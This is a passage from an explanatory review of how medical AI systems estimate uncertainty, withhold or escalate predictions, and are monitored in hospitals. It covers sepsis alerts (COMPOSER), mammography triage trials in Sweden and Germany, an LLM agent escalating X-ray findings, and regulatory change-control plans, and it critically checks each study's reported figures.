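| Any of a list of chronic conditions | 0.82 | 49% | 54% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.96 | 36% | 69% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.84 | 51% | 75% |

Liu and colleagues credit the uncertainty information for the lower referral rates, but the comparison does not isolate its effect, because the single network lacked both the 50 probabilities and the entropy scores. Both scores are calculated from those probabilities, so in principle they give the second network no new information, although they may make a useful pattern easier to learn. For the two chest X-ray tasks, the entropy of the networks' votes was zero for every patient, so it could not have helped distinguish them. A clean ablation would keep the 50 probabilities and remove only the entropy scores.

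For heart attacks, the second network was barely better than a simple cut-off on split votes. To reach an F1 score of 0.90, it referred 49% of patients, compared with 51% for the cut-off. Its clearest advantage was on the X-rays, where a cut-off on the votes could not work. At its strictest setting for fluid around the lungs, it gave a prediction for 18% of cases, and 99.7% of those predictions were correct.

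These referral rates may not apply in a hospital. The researchers discarded patients from the larger class until sick and healthy cases were about equally common. They also divided the data only into training and test sets, so they did not fix an operating point on separate data before testing. They compared the systems at F1 scores they selected from a range of settings.

### Passing uncertainty to an AI agent

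When another AI system acts on a model's output, how it receives the uncertainty can matter as much as the estimate itself. Hauke and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with their chest X-ray model and an agent built on GPT-5.1. For each of eight findings per patient, the agent either accepted the model's answer or escalated, for example by requesting a radiologist's second reading or a CT scan.

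Adding the standard deviation across dropout passes to the probabilities only slightly improved detection of the model's errors. The AUROC rose from 0.74 with the probabilities alone to 0.77 with both scores (95% confidence interval for the gain, 0.014 to 0.033).

The experiment with the agent had four versions. The agent received either the probabilities alone or both scores, presented as raw numbers or converted into a flag that marked each finding "elevated risk" or "normal". The researchers trained the flag and chose its cut-off on validation data, then tested all four versions on 500 other patients. The agent caught 63% of the model's errors when it received both scores as raw numbers and 79% when it received them as a flag. When the agent received only the probabilities, using a flag instead of raw numbers raised the share of errors caught by 11 percentage points.

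The effect was largest in the half of the findings with above-median uncertainty. The rate at which the agent accepted a wrong answer fell from 8.5% to 2.7%, while escalations rose from 66% to 84%. If both rates refer to all findings in that half, the agent accepted 34% of answers before and 16% afterwards. Escalating the additional answers at random would have lowered the 8.5% to 4.0%, so most of the fall came from accepting fewer answers. The rest came from better selection, which reduced the share of accepted answers that were wrong from 25% to 17%.

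This result favours having the diagnostic software do the arithmetic and pass on a recommendation. The evidence comes from one hospital's X-rays and one agent, and newer language models may be better at interpreting raw scores. GPT-5.1 also wrote the clinicians' request notes, and no clinician judged whether the escalations were sensible.

### MedBayes-Lite and rescaled confidence

In *MedBayes-Lite*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2025) built a three-part layer for language models that answer medical questions. The software averages 15 dropout passes, applies temperature scaling, and abstains if an entropy-based confidence score is below a cut-off. An optional component changes how the model weighs words according to their uncertainty, but the researchers left it off in every experiment.

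Their ablation used PubMedBERT, a small language model trained on biomedical text, and 3,683 multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The table shows results at a fixed confidence cut-off of 0.7, except for the last column, which averages over all levels of coverage.

| Version | Calibration error | Questions answered | Accuracy of answers | Average selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
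| Original model | 25.5% | 54.1% | 57.1% | 37.6% |
| Dropout only | 9.2% | 19.8% | 73.4% | 39.5% |
| Temperature scaling only | 8.1% | 21.7% | 72.1% | 37.5% |
| Full system | 3.0% | 10.2% | 81.1% | 39.5% |

Temperature scaling alone achieved most of the improvement in calibration. No version ranked the answers noticeably better than the original model. The accuracy of the accepted answers rose because rescaling pushed most questions below the fixed cut-off. Raising the cut-off on the original model could have achieved the same accuracy. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the layer changes the confidence scale but not the order of the predictions.

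They emphasise a different result, a sharp fall in confident wrong answers to questions classed as high-severity. On a set of US licensing-exam questions unlike the training questions, the rate fell from about 21% to nearly zero for both models tested. The layer achieved this by withholding most answers from models that were too inaccurate for the task. At the 0.7 cut-off, the share of questions PubMedBERT answered fell from 54% to 2.6%. For BioBERT, a similar model, it fell from 49% to 0.2%, or about 2 of the 973 questions, and the few answers it still gave were right only 14% of the time.

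Average confidence also hardly changed when the researchers altered numbers in the questions, such as vital signs, even though errors of this kind matter in medicine. On models that were already well calibrated, the layer brought no benefit, and ensembles of separately trained models ranked answers better.

### What happens after a referral

None of these studies examines what happens after a case is referred. Liu and colleagues calculated an overall score by assuming that every referred patient gets the right diagnosis. In TRUECAM's error rate, a withheld patient likewise never counts as an error. In the test for collapsed lungs, Liu and colleagues' system answered 49 of every 100 cases and got about 8 wrong. If doctors misdiagnosed 10% of the 51 referred cases, total errors would rise to about 13. A doctor's usual error rate may be too low for this calculation, since the referred patients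 are often the hardest to diagnose.

The scores also give no penalty for referrals. On the entrance-exam questions, the full MedBayes-Lite system gave about 21 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the original model at the same cut-off, but it referred 44 more questions. If a referral is more than about half as bad as a wrong answer, the original model is the better choice. TRUECAM with a 95% target made about 10 fewer errors with 15 referrals, so it breaks even when a referral is about two thirds as bad as an error. Both calculations assume that all errors are equally bad and that the person who takes over makes none.

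Stored cases also don't show how staff would have responded to the system. Zhang and colleagues note that pathologists may accept or override TRUECAM's answers depending on the slide and their experience, and that the effect on patients is unknown. A pathologist who trusts the guarantee may look less carefully at a slide that has passed every check. Measuring this effect requires a study in which pathologists see the system's output before they make the diagnosis.

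## Evidence from use in hospitals and screening programmes

Hospitals and screening programmes have used two kinds of safeguard on enough patients to measure the results. COMPOSER, a sepsis model developed at UC San Diego, withholds its prediction when a patient's record looks unfamiliar or incomplete. Breast-screening programmes in Sweden and Germany use cut-offs on an AI score to decide how closely radiologists look at each mammogram.

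### How COMPOSER withholds a prediction

COMPOSER estimates a patient's risk of sepsis every hour from 34 vital signs and laboratory tests, plus six other facts such as age. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe its three modules in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*.

Many of the results in a record are hours or days old. The software keeps each result until a new one replaces it, and uses an average for any test that nobody has done. The first module gives older results less weight by multiplying each one by

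$$f = \frac{2}{1 + e^{\alpha^2 \delta / 24}}$$

where δ is the number of hours since the measurement and α is a number learned in training for each test. With α = 1, a new lactate result counts in full, a day-old one at 54% and a three-day-old one at 9%. The developers scale the inputs so that the average is 0, so an old abnormal result gradually moves towards the average. A small network then condenses the weighted results into 40 features.

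An average that stands in for a missing lactate enters as 0 whatever its weight, so only the second module can flag the gap.

The second module compares the patient's features with two reference sets from the training data, one of septic and one of non-septic patients. To choose the records for these sets, the developers searched for the limits on missing data and prediction error that gave the best results, treating a missed case of sepsis as worse than a false alarm. The sets therefore favour fairly complete records that the model classified well.

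COMPOSER measures how similar the patient is to each of two sets of reference cases, one septic and one non-septic, taken as a whole. It then finds the share of cases in each set that fit the set no better than the patient does. The record passes if this share is above 5% for either set. For example, if 30 of 1,000 septic cases and 200 of 1,000 non-septic cases fit no better than the patient, the shares are 3% and 20%, and the record passes. If the shares were 3% and 2%, COMPOSER would label the hour "indeterminate" and give no risk score. The separate septic set matters because a very ill patient may look nothing like an ordinary one but still resemble the septic reference cases.

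The third module is a neural network that turns the features of accepted records into a risk between 0 and 1. COMPOSER raises an alarm when this risk exceeds a cut-off, which the developers set to detect 80% of the septic hours in the training data. The system combines an out-of-distribution detector with a probability threshold, but has no Bayesian estimate of uncertainty. It uses conformal prediction only to set the detector's cut-off.

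### What the 2021 validation measured

Shashikumar and colleagues trained and tested COMPOSER on the records of 515,720 patients in intensive care units and emergency departments at UC San Diego and Emory University. Of more than 6 million hourly predictions, COMPOSER withheld about 20% of those for non-septic hours and 8% of those for septic hours.

If the reference sets were random samples, the detector would withhold at most about 5% of predictions for similar patients. In intensive care it withheld 25% to 28% of predictions for non-septic patients, including new patients at the hospital that supplied the training data. The share hardly changed between hospitals, so most of the withheld records were probably incomplete or hard to classify, and relatively few were unfamiliar because they came from a different hospital.

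COMPOSER attempts a prediction every hour, so withholding some rarely left a patient with none. In a typical group, only 1.1% of septic patients had every prediction withheld during the hours that counted as septic. If a model reads only one scan per patient, withholding its prediction leaves that patient with none.

The researchers compared COMPOSER with a plain neural network at the second hospital, Emory. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct.

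| | Intensive care, plain network | Intensive care, COMPOSER | Emergency, plain network | Emergency, COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.296 | 0.043 | 0.172 | 0.038 |
| Specificity | 67.0% | 90.7% | 82.1% | 94.7% |
| AUROC | 0.910 | 0.925 | 0.910 | 0.938 |
| Positive predictive value | 23.0% | 24.3% | 13.0% | 13.4% |

False alarms fell by 86% in intensive care and 78% in the emergency department, but the share of alarms that were correct barely changed. This is possible only if the number of correct alarms fell almost as steeply, which would be a serious loss.

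However, the reported figures are inconsistent. In intensive care, 3% of the hours were septic. With a specificity of 67%, the plain network would raise about 32 false alarms in every 100 hours. Even if it detected all 3 septic hours, fewer than 9% of its alarms would be correct, and at 80% sensitivity only 7% would be. The same calculation for COMPOSER gives about 21%, close to the reported 24.3%. By this calculation, COMPOSER tripled the positive predictive value. In the emergency department, the inconsistency is in COMPOSER's figures. Its sensitivity and specificity imply a positive predictive value of about 27%, twice the reported value.

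A different way of counting alarms might explain this, since the researchers silenced the model for six hours after each alarm, but the main article does not reconcile the numbers. The fall in false alarms is better supported because the specificities also show it.

It is also uncertain how much of that fall came from withholding. Out of every 100 non-septic hours in intensive care, the plain network raised a false alarm in 33. COMPOSER withheld a prediction in about 26 and raised a false alarm in about 7 of the rest. Withholding could explain the whole difference only if nearly all of those 26 hours would otherwise have had false alarms. The plain network also lacked the first module, so some of the improvement may have come from that module's weighting of old results. Testing COMPOSER without the second module would have shown how much withholding contributed.

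The researchers also compared COMPOSER with a commercial alert from Epic, the company that makes UC San Diego's record system. In intensive care, COMPOSER raised 78% fewer false alarms than Epic's alert. In the emergency department, where the hospital later introduced COMPOSER, the false alarm rates were almost equal, at 0.047 per patient-hour for COMPOSER and 0.050 for Epic's alert. COMPOSER's clearer advantage there was earlier warning. Its alarms came a median of 2.1 hours before antibiotics were ordered, compared with 0.6 hours for Epic's.

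### The before-and-after study

UC San Diego switched on COMPOSER's alerts in two emergency departments on December 7, 2022. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before that date with 1,152 from the 145 days after. They used the earlier data in a statistical model to forecast what would have happened without the alerts.

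| | Before | Forecast without alerts | Observed with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% (9.8% to 13.0%) | 9.5% |
| Patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Transfers to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

The study's main result is that mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than forecast, a relative reduction of 17%, which corresponds to 22 more survivors. The observed rate fell by only 0.8 points, or about 9 patients, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the forecast that deaths would have risen.

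A rise was plausible because the alerts started in winter, when sepsis is deadlier. The model also adjusted for patient numbers, age, other illnesses and COVID-19. But its data covered only two earlier winters, both during the pandemic.

Every emergency department in the system used COMPOSER, so the researchers had no comparison group from the same months. They report no other quality-improvement campaign at the time, but the launch included training sessions and regular feedback for nurses, which could have improved care even without an accurate model. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

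The definition of sepsis could also have affected the result. The researchers counted patients as septic partly because doctors had ordered blood cultures and given several days of antibiotics. If alerts prompted doctors to do this for milder cases, the death rate among patients counted as septic would fall without anyone's survival improving. The number of septic patients rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day, but that could be a winter effect. The typical severity of illness was also the same in both periods, which makes it less likely that milder cases explain much of the fall in the death rate.

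These results do not isolate the effect of abstaining. The hospitals never ran COMPOSER without its second module, and the study does not report how often the live system withheld a prediction. The system sends no alert for an indeterminate hour, so abstaining could not have directly sped up any patient's treatment. It could have helped only by keeping false alarms rare enough for nurses to take the remaining alerts seriously.

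### Later work on COMPOSER

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the next version, which collects more information about doubtful cases instead of withholding an alert. A risk score above 0.75 triggers an alert as before. For scores from 0.5 to 0.75, a language model searches the clinical notes for signs such as fever, chest pain or a suspected bacterial infection. A separate calculation uses these signs to rank sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it, including heart failure and pulmonary embolism. In this range, the system sends an alert only if sepsis is among the five most likely conditions and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

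The researchers ran this system live on 754 emergency visits in May and June 2024 without showing nurses the alerts. Sensitivity stayed at 70.8%, while positive predictive value rose from 25.1% to 58.2%. However, the counting rules favoured the new system. An alert for a septic patient counted as correct if sepsis was among the top five conditions, but an alert for a non-septic patient counted as false only if sepsis ranked first. An unnecessary alert with sepsis in second place was therefore not counted as false. A simpler version, which looked only for signs of sepsis and did not rank other conditions, raised positive predictive value to 36.3%, which may be closer to the true gain.

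Two doctors reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection when the alarm went off. Many of the false alarms would therefore have drawn attention to patients who needed a doctor anyway.

*Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, a study of several hospitals, used COMPOSER's score to divide suspected sepsis into "probable" and "possible" cases. UC San Diego Health's *Study* (2026) announced a clinical study in which AI assessed the sepsis care patients had received. Neither study tested whether COMPOSER's alerts affected survival. Boussina and colleagues had called for randomised trials at several hospitals to test this.

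### Swedish mammograms: one reader or two

Unlike COMPOSER, AI for breast screening has been tested in a randomised trial. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although more than 99% of the women have no cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI score could be used to decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a safety analysis of the first 80,000 women. The software, Transpara, gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. On scans scored 8 or higher, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists saw after a first look without the marks. If the software failed to score a scan, two radiologists read it as usual.

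| AI score | Women | Radiologists | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |
| No score | 306 | Two | 0 | 0 |

This is a cautious use of a probability threshold. The AI never clears a woman by itself, so if it wrongly gives her a low score, she is still assessed by one reader instead of two. When a technical failure leaves a score missing, the rule also gives the case more human attention.

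The full trial included almost 106,000 women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive.

To find out what radiologists missed at screening, researchers count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore ruled out an increase of 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but did not show that AI reduces interval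 cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

The trial tested the routing, the marks and the score together, so it cannot isolate the effect of the routing. Sending fewer scans to a second reader saves work but is unlikely to find more cancers, so the extra detection more probably came from the marks and from radiologists knowing the score. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* lists other limits: the trial used one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to introduce the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

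### German mammograms: two cut-offs

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German PRAIM study, in which the software used two thresholds. It tagged the 57% of scans that scored below the lower threshold as "normal". For the 1.5% that scored above the upper threshold, it showed a warning, called the safety net, only if a radiologist judged the scan to be clear. The warning pointed to the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. The software gave no opinion on the remaining scans, which amounts to abstaining on intermediate scores, as Chow's rule recommends.

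The study included 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. After adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval, 5.7% to 30.8%). Radiologists using AI called back slightly fewer women for further tests.

PRAIM was not randomised, and much of the increase in detection it reported depended on statistical adjustment. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software, and some preferred to use it for scans already tagged normal. Without adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 with the software and 6.0 without it, a difference of about 8%. More than half of the adjusted increase consisted of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous.

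The safety net provides more direct evidence. Radiologists saw its warning on 2,233 scans that they had judged clear and changed their minds on 1,077 of them. This led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group. The second radiologist might have spotted some of these cancers without the warning.

Radiologists found 20 cancers among the scans in the AI group that the software had tagged normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read those scans, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and 15% fewer women would have been called back. Yao and Chae (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that, in a Norwegian study of three-dimensional mammograms, having radiologists read only the high-risk scans would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Neither calculation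 includes cancers that both the software and the radiologists might have missed.

Clinicians can also use a score to decide which women to send for a better test. Gudmundsson (2026) explains in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* that MRI finds more tumours than mammography but takes too many resources to offer to everyone. The Swedish ScreenTrustMRI trial used AI to find women at high risk among those with normal mammograms. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who then had an MRI. The MRI provides new information that a second radiologist would not get from looking at the same mammogram.

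### What clinicians do with a flag

Nurses at UC San Diego mostly acted on COMPOSER's alerts. The two departments generated about 235 a month, or fewer than two per nurse. Nurses chose the response "will notify MD immediately" for about 55% of alerts and closed only 5.9% without responding. These shares stayed steady over the five months, so the study found no sign of alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings that are too frequent. At Michigan, by contrast, nurses' complaints led the hospital to pause a different sepsis alert early in the pandemic.

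Patients whose nurse notified a doctor got antibiotics sooner. For an 80-year-old man with typical scores, Boussina and colleagues estimate 7.7 hours from arrival to antibiotics if the nurse notified a doctor and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. Nurses presumably notified doctors about the patients who looked sickest, so the difference does not measure the effect of the alert.

German radiologists rejected just over half of the safety-net warnings. When the study appeared, nobody knew how many of these 1,156 warnings had pointed to real cancers. Eisemann and colleagues planned to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

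Conversely, staff may look less carefully at cases without a flag. Radiologists in PRAIM spent an average of 39 seconds on scans tagged normal and 67 seconds on other scans. Some of that difference is reasonable, because normal scans are easier to read. A better test compares scans that the software rated normal in both groups, because radiologists in the control group read them without its help.

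| Scans that the AI rated normal | Read with AI | Read without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women called back per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

These rates, calculated from the study's counts, show that radiologists who used the AI software found cancers about half as often in such scans. Over-reliance would produce this pattern, but these radiologists also called back slightly more of the women, which careless readers would not do. The numbers of cancers are also small (20 against 25), and radiologists chose which scans to read with AI, so the two groups of women may have differed. The result justifies looking for over-reliance in later data but does not establish it.

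In the Swedish trial, the false-positive rate was the same with and without AI, which Lång and colleagues take as a sign that the scores did not mislead radiologists. They warn that over-reliance on the system could grow once studies have shown it is safe. PRAIM's designers tried to limit over-reliance by showing the warning only after the radiologist had reached a judgement.

All of these flags concern high or low risk. There is much less evidence on how staff respond to a warning that the model's prediction is uncertain. In 2021, Shashikumar and colleagues cited one study in which a message about unusual cases helped people notice and correct a model's mistakes, but they acknowledged that it was not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They suggested sorting indeterminate cases by risk score and amount of missing data, so that a record with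 many gaps could prompt a request for more blood tests.

The system that UC San Diego introduced in 2022 did not include this. Nurses saw an alert only if the score passed the cut-off, so they saw nothing when the hour was indeterminate or low-risk. For the woman without a lactate result, COMPOSER might correctly classify her case as indeterminate, but her nurse would not know. The design is safe as long as staff treat the absence of an alert as no information and continue to look for sepsis as they normally would.

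*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reviewed studies published up to May 2025 and found them too varied to combine. Their outcomes ranged from deaths to how often staff followed alerts.

### The rate of flags as an early warning

Shashikumar and colleagues proposed using the weekly or monthly share of cases flagged as indeterminate to trigger a planned update of the model. A hospital can count these flags every day, but it may wait months or years to learn which predictions were wrong.

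Google's mammography system shows how such a count can help (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). The researchers set its cut-off using British scans from about 2016, and it flagged 6.5% of them. In 2023 they ran it at 12 London sites without letting it affect care. It flagged 11.3% of scans at one of the two screening services and 12.3% at the other. After about two weeks the researchers chose a stricter cut-off, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

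The AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and the new scans, so checking how well the system ranked women would not have revealed the problem. The distribution of scores had shifted, which changed what a fixed cut-off meant. New equipment may have contributed, because in the older data the system flagged 10.9% of scans from a newer machine, compared with 6.3% from its predecessor.

The problem showed up quickly in the flag rate because flags are much more common than cancers. The first service had processed 1,358 scans before the change. At the old rate, the system would have flagged about 88 of them, give or take 9, but it flagged about 153. The same scans would contain only about 10 cancers, far too few to show whether accuracy had changed.

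A software update can also shift the scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. The share of interval cancers given the top score stayed at about 45%. A programme that keeps its cut-off at 10 after the update is therefore using a different rule from the one tested in Sweden.

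A hospital cannot tell from a change in the flag rate alone what caused it. Patients may be sicker, as some were when COVID-19 arrived. The rate can also stay the same while a model gets worse. COMPOSER detected 70.5% of septic hours in Emory's emergency department, compared with 78.1% at its home hospital, but it withheld a similar share of predictions as indeterminate in both places, so a hospital monitoring only that share would have missed the decline.

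UC San Diego therefore uses a dashboard to track the median of every input and show whether it stays within the range seen in training. Staff also check sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks. A written plan sets the level of performance at which they must retrain the model, which they had not needed to do when Boussina and colleagues published their results.

### What regulators ask for

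A predetermined change control plan is a document in which the developer sets out in advance what will trigger a change to the software and how to make it. Regulators have to allow for such changes because the software rarely stays the same for long. During PRAIM, the manufacturer updated its product ten times and the underlying AI models three times. European rules also required the manufacturer to monitor the product after it went on sale, and it tracked the AI's predictions live.

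Shashikumar and colleagues noted in 2021 that the US Food and Drug Administration treats false positives and false negatives as key factors when it weighs a device's benefits and risks. A withheld answer is neither, so a reviewer comparing two devices also needs their coverage, the share of cases each one answers. The agency's non-binding 2025 draft guidance addresses the safeguards more directly, because it also covers input quality, thresholds and calibration.

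The British screening programme requires two human readers for every mammogram, so it would have to change its guidelines before an AI could replace one reader. Kelly and colleagues add that the programme would still need a way to call in a second person for scans the AI cannot process. When they ran their study, the national screening software could not record an AI's result automatically. It also required a reason for each recall, which the AI did not provide.
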